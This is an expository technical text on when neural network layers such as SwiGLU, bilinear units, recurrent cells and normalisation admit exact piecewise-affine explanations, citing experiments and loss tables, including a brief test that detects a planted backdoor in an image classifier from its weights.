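Most current language models don't use Swish on its own. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, whose users include Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU layer multiplies the input by two different matrices, applies SiLU to one result, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. With weight vectors $u$ and $g$, a single hidden unit computes

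$$(u \cdot x)\;\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) .$$

This unit is still not piecewise affine if ReLU replaces SiLU, because it outputs the quadratic $(u \cdot x)(g \cdot x)$ wherever $g \cdot x$ is positive. For example, if $u \cdot x = x_1 + 1$ and $g \cdot x = x_1$, the output is $x_1^2 + x_1$ for positive $x_1$ and zero otherwise. A quadratic is analytic, so by the earlier argument, dividing the input space more finely cannot make it affine. The regions also have curved boundaries from the second layer on, because a gate there switches where a quadratic function of the input crosses zero.

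| Hidden unit | Formula | Within a region of one layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\text{ReLU}(g \cdot x)$ | Affine |
| Squared ReLU | $\text{ReLU}(g \cdot x)^2$ | Quadratic or zero |
| ReGLU | $(u \cdot x)\,\text{ReLU}(g \cdot x)$ | Quadratic or zero |
| dReLU | $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x)\,\text{ReLU}(g \cdot x)$ | Quadratic or zero |
| Bilinear | $(u \cdot x)(g \cdot x)$ | Quadratic, with one region for all inputs |
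| SwiGLU | $(u \cdot x)\,\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)$ | No linear or quadratic regions |

### Reading the weights of bilinear layers

A gated layer without its activation function is a bilinear layer. One quadratic formula describes it exactly for every input, so there are no regions to count. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) uses this formula to interpret trained layers from their weights alone.

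Any output of a bilinear layer without biases has the form $x^{\mathsf T} Q x$, where the symmetric matrix $Q$ says how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Such a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so the output can be written without any cross terms:

$$x^{\mathsf T} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

For example, $x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2$. Each eigenvector is a pattern to compare with the input, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match raises or lowers the output. This explanation is less direct than an affine one because, with the squares, an input that matches a pattern has the same effect as one that matches its negative.

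The full matrix for a 784-pixel image has 307,720 separate entries per class, compared with 784 weights in a region's affine map. It is readable only if a few eigenvectors dominate, as they did in the digit classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The most important ones resembled strokes of the digit, and were similar when the researchers retrained the network from a different initialization. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which showed overfitting.

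A harder test used a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier labelled digit images by whether they resembled a particular hidden picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier researchers had solved the puzzle on a conventional network using several methods and access to the data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the hidden picture. This is good evidence that the method can recover a real mechanism, although the rule in this task is itself close to a squared similarity.

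The analysis is less tidy for language models. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features. In one layer they found a circuit that flips the sentiment of the predicted next word after a negation such as "not". One of its features becomes active when a negation coincides with a leaning towards negative words, and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with that feature's activation overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. For most features, the correlation on active inputs was above 0.75. Because the autoencoders depend on a data set, the analysis no longer rests on weights alone, and an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

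Depth brings back a version of the counting problem. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so two layers on a 784-pixel image give a table of about $4 \times 10^{11}$ coefficients per output. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid writing out this table by working through the layers one at a time. Their method uses the weights of two whole networks to compute a similarity score, which is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, by contrast, even deciding whether two networks compute the same function is hard in the worst case.

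They tested the score on a hidden backdoor by training an image classifier to output "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the change, and comparing outputs on those images barely distinguished the networks before and after it was made (a gap of 0.09 in average similarity). The weight-based score gave a gap of 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". It showed that the function had changed and which output was affected, but the experiments provide less evidence about which parts of the network were responsible.

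### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared small language models of about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss (prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the difference nearly disappeared because bilinear layers take less computation.

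In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear layers and SwiGLU performed about equally. A version that also replaced attention with a polynomial needed roughly 4% more data. Smaller models did much worse in polynomial form, perhaps because the training settings suited the standard design. Riggs's estimate for the polynomial attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better, and either result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

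An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that existing models can be fine-tuned to use bilinear layers, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the need to train such layers from scratch as a practical obstacle. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers, for a further 120 million tokens while gradually lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0, which made every gate linear. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that kept its nonlinear gates, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model behaves slightly differently from the original, so its weights explain the original only approximately.

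### Going back to ReLU

Several groups have put ReLU back into language models, mostly to save computation, since a unit that outputs zero needs no further processing. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in Llama 7B, then trained both models on 30 billion more tokens. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama. Falcon's feed-forward layers, which have no gate, became piecewise affine, but Llama's gated layers became piecewise quadratic. In both models, attention and normalisation remained obstacles to an exact piecewise-linear explanation.

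Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the choice of activation function hardly matters, and attribute part of the drop to the short retraining. Later measurements show a modest but real cost. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained gated models from scratch and measured the loss on new text:

| Activation in the gate | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
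|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mix of both, then ReLU for the last 5% of training | 2.138 | 1.992 |

A ReLU unit that is off receives no gradient and may stop learning. The random mix lets gradients through for most of the training, and it removed more than half of the gap. Converting a finished model can also work well if its units are already mostly off. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that switching from GELU to ReLU with one pass of fine-tuning lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and did not lower it at all for some models. Training had already pushed most of the units' inputs below zero, where GELU's output is small, so switching to ReLU changed little.

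ReLU can also make the explanation of a layer much shorter. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with ReLU gates and a small penalty on the size of the activations. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 hidden units in a layer were active for an average token, and mean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. Each layer's output for a token is then a sum of about 30 terms, though each term is still a product of two functions of the input. The comparison model also used ReLU, so these figures don't show how replacing SiLU with ReLU affects accuracy.

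dReLU, the variant with ReLU on both branches, increases the number of zeros but keeps the product too. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) notes that models converted to it recovered most of their original performance after further training.

SwiGLU's advantage may grow at larger scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared it with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that the gap widened with computing power, reaching 1% of the training loss. The paper estimates that this is equivalent to 20–25% faster training, or 15–20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower computation. It recommends SwiGLU as the default for nGPT, a variant of the transformer. This comparison doesn't isolate the performance lost by requiring an affine description, because squared ReLU is piecewise quadratic and only SwiGLU has a gate.

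## Does recurrence break the affine description?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a heart monitor. It keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier elements to later ones, and updates it at every step. With ReLU units, the simplest update is

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

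where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ stay the same throughout. After the last step $T$, the network computes an output such as $y = v \cdot h_T + c$.

This kind of recurrence does not break the affine description. For a sequence of fixed length $T$, writing out the updates one after another gives a feed-forward network with $T$ hidden layers that share the same weights. The network is therefore piecewise affine in the whole sequence, treated as one long input. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) also considers updates that are themselves multi-layer ReLU networks, which only add more layers per step. The description is no longer exact for recurrent networks that multiply one function of the input by another, as most widely used designs do.

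### How each past input gets its weight

As in a feed-forward network, let $D_t$ be the diagonal mask of ones and zeros for step $t$. Then $h_t = D_t(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, and substituting this into itself back to the first step gives

$$y = c + \sum_{k=1}^{T} v^{\mathsf T} (D_T W)(D_{T-1} W)\cdots(D_{k+1} W)\, D_k\,(U x_k + b) \;+\; v^{\mathsf T}(D_T W)\cdots(D_1 W)\,h_0 .$$

The weight vector for input $x_k$ is the product $v^{\mathsf T} D_T W \cdots D_{k+1} W D_k U$. Each step after $k$ adds one more factor of $W$ and one more mask. Monke and colleagues derive the same products for RENTT, and treat the initial state $h_0$ as an extra input if it isn't zero.

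A single unit with $h_t = \text{ReLU}(0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting from zero, turns the inputs 2, −0.5 and 1 into the states 2, 0.5 and 1.25. The unit is on throughout, so the inputs have weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in the final state, and their contributions are 0.5 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If the second input drops to −3, the states become 2, 0 and 1. The weights become 0, 0 and 1 because the unit is off at the second step, which keeps the first two inputs from contributing to the final state.

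Even when no unit switches off, old inputs can lose their influence. If $W$ shrinks every vector by at least half, the weight of an input from 20 steps ago falls by a factor of at least a million. If $W$ stretches vectors, old inputs can instead get very large weights. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) explains that the same repeated multiplication by $W$ makes gradients vanish or explode during training, which is why simple recurrent networks were hard to train to learn long-range dependencies.

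In *A Max-Affine Spline Perspective of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Baraniuk, Wang and Balestriero (2019) interpret the network's weights as a template that depends on the input. The output is high when the input matches the template. They also show that the network builds up its division of the input space step by step.

They also use the affine map to explain why starting training from a random hidden state, instead of zero, works like a penalty on large weights. Suppose the initial state is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, too small to switch any unit, and let $a$ be the weight vector that multiplies it in the formula above. The noise then raises the average squared error by exactly $\sigma^2\|a\|^2$, so training favours a small $a$. In their experiments, random initial states brought simple recurrent networks close to the best results of the time.

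### More steps, more regions

In the decision trees of Monke and colleagues, each level tests whether one unit is on or off, so the depth is multiplied by the number of steps. For a network with 50 recurrent units, the tree would be 50 levels deep for one step and 5,000 levels deep for 100 steps.

Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, prove a limit on the number of pieces in a simple case. The network receives a single number $x$ at step 0 and no input after that. With $m$ units, its output after step $t$ has at most

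$$(m+1)^{t+1} - 1$$

breakpoints as a function of $x$. For three units and $t = 4$, this is 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023. The proof is the earlier layer-by-layer count for a single input. On each existing interval, every unit's input crosses zero at most once, so each step multiplies the number of intervals by at most $m+1$.

Sharing weights between steps doesn't prevent exponential growth. The tent network from earlier is already a recurrent network in all but name, because its layers repeat the same weights. As a recurrent network, its update is

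$$h_1 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(2h_1 - 4h_2 + x), \qquad h_2 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(2h_1 - 4h_2 + x - \tfrac12),$$

where $x$ is present only at step 0. Ten updates produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1 from just 11 weights and biases, compared with 61 in the feed-forward version.

The number of pieces can also grow without limit while the network stays the same. Abadie and colleagues prove that for every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, some ReLU recurrent network with at most 5,320 units gets arbitrarily close to it by running longer. For $x^2$, the error at step $t$ is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-t/216}$ from step 5,400 onwards. But a straight piece over an interval of length $\ell$ differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ somewhere, so a smaller error requires shorter pieces. Together, these bounds imply that the network's output has at least about 2,900 breakpoints at step 5,400.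 This minimum doubles every 432 steps, so no finite list of affine maps from $x$ to the output can cover every running time.

When a sequence has a new input at each step, each sequence length also needs its own list of weights, because a list for ten-word sentences has no entry for an eleventh word.

### Explaining one step at a time

A finite list is possible if it covers only a single update. As a function of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, an update with $m$ units has at most $2^m$ activation patterns, and the same list works at every step, however long the sequence is.

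However, this explanation treats the previous hidden state as given. In the one-unit example with inputs 2, −0.5 and 1, the explanation of the last step is $0.5h_2 + x_3$, so the previous state contributes 0.25 and the new input contributes 1. This is correct but doesn't show that the 0.25 combines +0.5 from the first input with −0.25 from the second. In a trained network, the hidden state may be hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. Tracing them back to the inputs requires unrolling the network, and the number of regions then grows with the number of time steps again.

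### Gates multiply

The best-known recurrent designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). An LSTM keeps a memory $c_t$ and updates it by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are sigmoid functions of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. They decide how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content $g_t$, which comes from a tanh, to add. A third gate multiplies $\tanh(c_t)$ to give the hidden state. A GRU uses a gate $z_t$ to mix old and new content, with $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot g_t$.

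Gates help with long sequences because a memory entry can persist for many steps while its gate $f_t$ stays close to 1. But with gates, even a single step generally has no exact piecewise-affine description. Sigmoid and tanh are analytic, so by the argument in the previous section, the update is affine on an open set of inputs only if it is affine everywhere.

A gated update still isn't piecewise affine when the sigmoid is replaced with straight pieces. Suppose a gate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 x$ for $x$ between −2 and 2, 0 below that range and 1 above it. If the gate multiplies the memory $c$, the new memory is $\tfrac12 c + \tfrac14 xc$ inside the range, which is quadratic. Raising $x$ by 1 adds 0.25 to the memory if $c = 1$, but 1 if $c = 4$. The update is affine only where the gate is fully open or fully closed. Over several steps the gates also multiply each other, so the degree of the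 polynomial can keep growing.

Transformers have largely replaced gated recurrent networks in language modelling, partly because recurrent networks had to process training sequences one step at a time. *ParaRNN* (2025) removes this bottleneck, and classical nonlinear recurrent networks trained with it performed competitively with modern architectures. Explaining recurrent networks may therefore become more important again.

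### Linear recurrence and Mamba

State-space models avoid the bottleneck by making the recurrence itself linear:

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t .$$

With fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, input $x_k$ has weight $A^{T-k}B$ in the final state for every possible sequence. The recurrence therefore has only one region, however long it runs, and an input's weight depends only on how long ago it arrived. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reports that removing the nonlinearity from a recurrent network's update improved accuracy on most tasks in a benchmark of long sequences. The models still need nonlinear feed-forward blocks between the recurrent layers. The whole network is piecewise affine if these blocks use ReLU, but not if they use GELU or gating.

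Mamba, a widely used state-space model, computes its matrices from the input, so the update becomes $s_t = A(x_t)s_{t-1} + B(x_t)x_t$. For a given input sequence, each update is still linear in the state, so training can run in parallel. But the update multiplies terms that depend on the inputs, so the affine description fails for the same reason as in a gated cell. If $B(x_t)$ is proportional to $x_t$, for example, even the first step contains $x_t^2$.

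Input-dependent matrices are less of a problem when the inputs are symbols from a short list, such as letters. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a recurrent network in which each symbol selects its own affine update and there is no other nonlinearity. For a given text, the prediction is then an exact sum with one term per symbol. But changing a symbol also changes the matrix that multiplies the contributions of all earlier symbols, so these terms don't show what the network would predict for a different text.

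### Linearising around fixed points

For an LSTM or a tanh network that is already in use, researchers often settle for a local approximation. David Sussillo and Omri Barak popularised the method in 2013. It looks for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update $F$ is approximately affine:

$$F(h) \approx h^* + J(h - h^*),$$

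where $J$ is the Jacobian of the update at $h^*$. Its eigenvalues describe what happens to small deviations. Those with absolute value below 1 belong to directions in which a deviation fades, those close to 1 to directions in which the network remembers it, and those above 1 to directions in which it grows.

A single unit with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The slope is 2 at 0, so nearby states move away from it, and about 0.17 at the outer points, so nearby states settle there. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value. The fixed points and slopes give a useful explanation of the mechanism that would not be obvious from a list of weights for one step.

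A linear approximation around a fixed point is accurate only near that point. From a state of 0.1, the approximation around zero predicts 0.2, and the unit moves to 0.197. From 0.5, it predicts 1, but the unit moves to 0.76. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) criticises fixed-point analysis mainly for not describing how the network moves from one local pattern of behaviour to another.

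A switching linear model consists of a set of linear updates and a rule for choosing between them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo built one in 2021 from the Jacobians of a recurrent network. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, argue that these models are often difficult to fit beyond a few dimensions, and that most of them are discontinuous where they switch between updates.

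### Recurrent networks with only a few ReLUs

Fixed-point analysis is exact for a piecewise-linear recurrent network. If we replace the tanh unit above with one that computes $2h_{t-1}$ and clips the result to between −1 and 1, the new unit still stores one bit. It has three regions, each with one fixed point, at −1, 0 and 1, and the affine update is exact within each region.

If a region's update is $z \mapsto Fz + b$ and $I - F$ is invertible, the region's only possible fixed point is $(I - F)^{-1}b$, and it is a fixed point of the network if it lies inside the region. But with ReLU on all $M$ units there can be $2^M$ regions to check, which is more than a million for 20 units. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brenner, Hess and colleagues, 2022) describes a network whose units have more kinks, which lets it represent complicated dynamics with fewer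 dimensions. Networks of this type still tend to need many regions.

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues designed an almost-linear recurrent network that applies ReLU to only $P$ of its units and leaves the rest linear, so it has at most $2^P$ regions. They trained such networks to imitate two standard examples of chaos, the Rössler and Lorenz systems, and two human recordings.

| System | ReLU units | Regions used | What the main regions capture |
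|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 1 | 2 | An outward spiral, and a half-turn that leads back to it |
| Lorenz | 2 | 3 | Two spiralling lobes, and the saddle between them |
| Heart (ECG) | 2 | 3 | Rising activity, falling activity, and the Q wave of the heartbeat |
| Brain (fMRI, one person) | 3 | 8 | An unstable spiral, and a region that pulls activity towards it |

The Rössler and Lorenz results closely match minimal models that mathematicians had built by hand. The regions were nearly the same across 20 training runs, whereas networks with ReLU on every unit divided the space differently from run to run. This consistency partly answers the objection that region borders are mostly arbitrary results of training, at least for networks with almost no borders beyond those they need.

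Recording which region the state is in at each step gives a sequence of labels. Brenner and colleagues prove that this sequence eventually becomes constant if and only if the network settles at a fixed point, and eventually becomes periodic if and only if the network settles into a cycle. The proof assumes that the network doesn't diverge and that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) also describes using the labels to measure how often a network occupies each regime and how often it switches.

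The smallest models reproduce the overall structure of a system but not its exact shape. An almost perfect match to the Rössler system required ten ReLU units. One such network visited only 45 of its 1,024 possible regions, and four of those contained 80% of the points. The affine maps describe the trained network exactly, but they explain a heart or a brain only as well as the network imitates it.

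### How few ReLUs are enough?

Brenner and Koppe tested almost-linear networks on tasks that require memory. A network with no ReLU units classified film reviews as positive or negative about as well as one with 100. The network without ReLU units added up the sentiment of the words along a single direction, which accounted for 98% of the variation in its state. One ReLU unit was often enough for a network to repeat eight symbols perfectly after a delay of 200 steps, and adding more made performance worse.

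Another task was to add two marked numbers in a long stream and ignore the rest. A linear network can't do this, because the weight it gives a number doesn't depend on whether the number is marked. A single ReLU unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude, and the trained network had learned to act as a gate. Gating requires multiplication only when the gate can be partly open. If the gate is always either open or closed, a ReLU is enough. For a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and a marker $m$ that is 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(x + m - 1)$ equals $x$ when $m = 1$ and 0 when $m = 0$.

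Other tasks needed many more ReLUs. SCAN is a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into a series of actions. Brenner and Koppe used one network to read the command and a second to produce the actions, each with 128 units. Linear networks got 20–30% of the sequences right, and performance was still unreliable with ReLU on up to four units in each network. With ReLU on 32 units in each, accuracy exceeded 99.9%, but 32 ReLUs allow about 4.3 billion activation patterns at every step. When Brenner and Koppe trained one network on 11 small tasks at once, having few ReLUs helped most when data were scarce. With 500 examples per task, networks with ReLU on every unit did best.

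Small models can also be hard to train, even when they are large enough in principle. Tamura and Tanaka first train a network with ten ReLU units, then gradually turn some of them into linear units while retraining the network to match the original. When choosing which units to change, they never merge two regions that each contain a fixed point, because a region can normally contain only one. A system with $Q$ fixed points therefore needs at least $Q$ regions, and so at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLU units.

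They tested this on chaotic systems and on a memory task in which pulses set the values of several bits. The chaotic systems included the Chua circuit, whose path winds around several centres, or "scrolls". The table shows how often each approach produced a successful minimal model.

| Task | Training a small network directly | Reducing a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
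| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras (another chaotic system) | 0% | 15% |
| Memory, 2 bits | 48% | 92% |
| Memory, 3 bits | 29% | 78% |

As with any retrained network, the affine maps are exact for the new network but not for the original. The reduced networks generally reproduced the chaotic systems less accurately than the originals did. For the Dadras system, they had only 22% of the fixed points in the right places, although the original networks had also missed some of them.

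## Do normalisation and preprocessing break the affine description?

Networks often rescale values between layers (normalisation) or before the first layer (preprocessing). Shifting and scaling by fixed amounts is an affine function, so it preserves the affine description and merges into the weights of a neighbouring layer. If the network computes the scale from the input, it divides one function of the input by another, and the result is generally not piecewise affine.

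### Batch normalisation folds into the weights

Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, standardises each unit's input across examples. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. During training, the mean and variance come from the current mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes together. After training, the layer uses stored averages $\bar\mu$ and $\bar v$ instead. If the layer before it computes $Wh + b$, the result is

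$$\gamma \odot \frac{Wh + b - \bar\mu}{\sqrt{\bar v + \varepsilon}} + \beta \;=\; SW\,h + S(b - \bar\mu) + \beta, \qquad S = \text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\bar v + \varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary layer with weights $SW$ and bias $S(b-\bar\mu)+\beta$ does exactly the same thing. For example, suppose a unit receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, with a stored mean of 1, a stored standard deviation of 2, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the normalised value is $3(x_1+x_2-2)/2 + 0.5$, or $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 2.5$.

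During training the layer is not affine, because the output for one example depends on the others in its mini-batch. This also affects where region borders end up. Hold a mini-batch fixed, and let $\bar h$ be the average of its inputs to the layer and $v$ the variance of $w \cdot h$ over the batch. A ReLU unit with weight vector $w$ then switches where

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \bar h - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\sqrt{v + \varepsilon} .$$

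The unit's own bias has cancelled and $\beta$ starts at zero, so every border in the layer initially passes through the centre of the batch. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, proved that this placement minimises the total squared distance between the borders and the batch. They also point out that the borders jitter between mini-batches, and argue that this pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples.

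Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, trained matching networks with and without batch normalisation on three small two-dimensional classification tasks. Using batch normalisation's stored averages, they counted every region in a square around the centre of the data.

| Task | Hidden layers | Regions without batch normalisation | Regions with it |
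|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 of 128 units | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 1 of 128 units | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform | 1 of 128 units | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of 128 units | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 of 64 units | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of 32 units | 2,617 | 38,255 |

In a single layer, most of the extra regions come from borders crossing inside the square. If 128 lines all pass through one point, they make only 256 regions. After training shifts each line slightly, most pairs still cross near the centre but at different points, so the count can approach the maximum of 8,257.

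Qi and colleagues argue that batch normalisation increases the number of linear regions near the data, but they did not prove it. Their argument assumes that more borders between regions pass near the data and that more of those borders cross there. Their measurements on MNIST and two collections of photographs supported the first assumption, but they could check the second only in two dimensions. If the pattern is general, explanations remain exact under batch normalisation, but each one holds for a smaller range of typical inputs.

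### LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the input's own size

Transformers normalise each token's vector separately, using only the numbers in that vector. RMSNorm divides by their root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which makes $r$ their standard deviation, and adds a learned shift at the end. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the subtraction, $\gamma$ and the shift can be folded into neighbouring layers. That leaves only the division by $r$, which poses the same problem in LayerNorm and RMSNorm. According to the machine-learning author Raschka, RMSNorm has largely replaced LayerNorm in current language models. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen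 and DeepSeek among the models that use RMSNorm.

For $x = (3, 4)$, with $\gamma = 1$ and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the scale is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$ and the output is about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the input to (6, 8) doubles the scale to about 7.07, so the output stays the same. An affine function could give the same output for both inputs only if it were constant along the line through them.

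RMSNorm is not affine on any region, however small. With a positive $\varepsilon$, it is analytic, so by the argument for smooth activation functions, if it were affine on any open set, it would be affine everywhere. But its output is bounded, and the only bounded affine functions are constants, whereas RMSNorm is not constant.

### Why the gradient times the input is zero

Let $n$ be any function whose output doesn't change when its input is multiplied by a positive number, so that $n(\alpha x) = n(x)$ for every $\alpha > 0$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and set $\alpha = 1$. The left side gives the Jacobian times the input, and the right side gives zero:

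$$J(x)\,x = 0 .$$

For RMSNorm the Jacobian is $\frac{1}{r}\left(I - xx^{\mathsf T}/\|x\|^2\right)$, which at (3, 4) is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.181 & -0.136 \\ -0.136 & 0.102 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by (3, 4) gives 0.543 − 0.543 = 0 in the first row and −0.407 + 0.407 = 0 in the second. With $\varepsilon$ included, the product is $\varepsilon/r^2$ times the output. For this input and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that factor is less than one in a million.

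This is a problem for gradient-times-input, a popular way of explaining predictions that multiplies each input value by its gradient and treats the products as contributions. In a ReLU network, the contributions and the region's bias add up to the output. After a normalisation layer, the contributions add up to zero, whatever the output is. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analyses gradient-times-input layer by layer to find where the contributions stop adding up as they do in a ReLU network.

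The alternative is to freeze the scale at 3.54. The layer then just divides by 3.54, and this matrix times (3, 4) returns the full output, (0.85, 1.13). Both descriptions are exact at (3, 4), but the tangent assigns the whole output to its constant, while the frozen version assigns it all to the weights. They also predict different responses to a change. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the frozen version predicts that the first output rises by 0.028 and the second stays put. In fact the first rises by 0.018 and the second falls by 0.014, because a larger $x_1$ also increases the scale that divides $x_2$. (A later section examines what happens when a whole model is frozen like this.)

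### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Freezing the scale would be harmless if it hardly varied between inputs. In GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, it varies little except at the first token of a text and at the markers between texts, where it is much larger. Even so, when Heimersheim replaced all the scales in GPT-2 Small with constants simultaneously, the model broke and further training could not repair it. Replacing the scales one layer at a time, with a little training after each step, worked. This took about 500 million tokens, or two hours on one GPU.

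Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced LayerNorm with

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ is still the average of the vector's entries but $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens at the moment of replacement. The result is an affine function of $x$. They began with the layers that feed the feed-forward blocks, working from first to last, then did the same for those that feed attention, and finished with the one before the output. The loss usually jumped after each removal and recovered with training. An extra penalty encouraged the model to keep its standard deviations similar across tokens.

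The table compares the results with those of control models that had the same amount of training but kept LayerNorm. OpenWebText is the collection of web pages used for training, and The Pile is a more varied collection of text.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText loss, kept | OpenWebText loss, removed | The Pile loss, kept | The Pile loss, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.851 | 2.885 |
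| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.575 | 2.658 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.750 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.467 | 130.220 |

On OpenWebText, removal raised the loss by 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025, and longer training did not close the gap. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is roughly what would result if GPT-2 Small had 93 million parameters instead of 117 million (the two papers give slightly different parameter counts for the same model).

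The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm comes from a tiny share of the text. Its median loss on The Pile was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original XL, and even the ranges covering 99.9% of cases were similar. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the loss was 2.399, compared with 2.382 for the control. They conclude that the model is extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences. A constant scale could plausibly cause this, since it cannot shrink an unusually large vector as LayerNorm would.

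Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, avoided the blow-up with a different procedure. They blended the normalised output with a fixed rescaling and gradually shifted the balance, in all layers at once, until only the fixed rescaling was left. GPT-2 XL reached a loss of 2.650 on The Pile with every LayerNorm removed, and 2.530 with only the last one kept.

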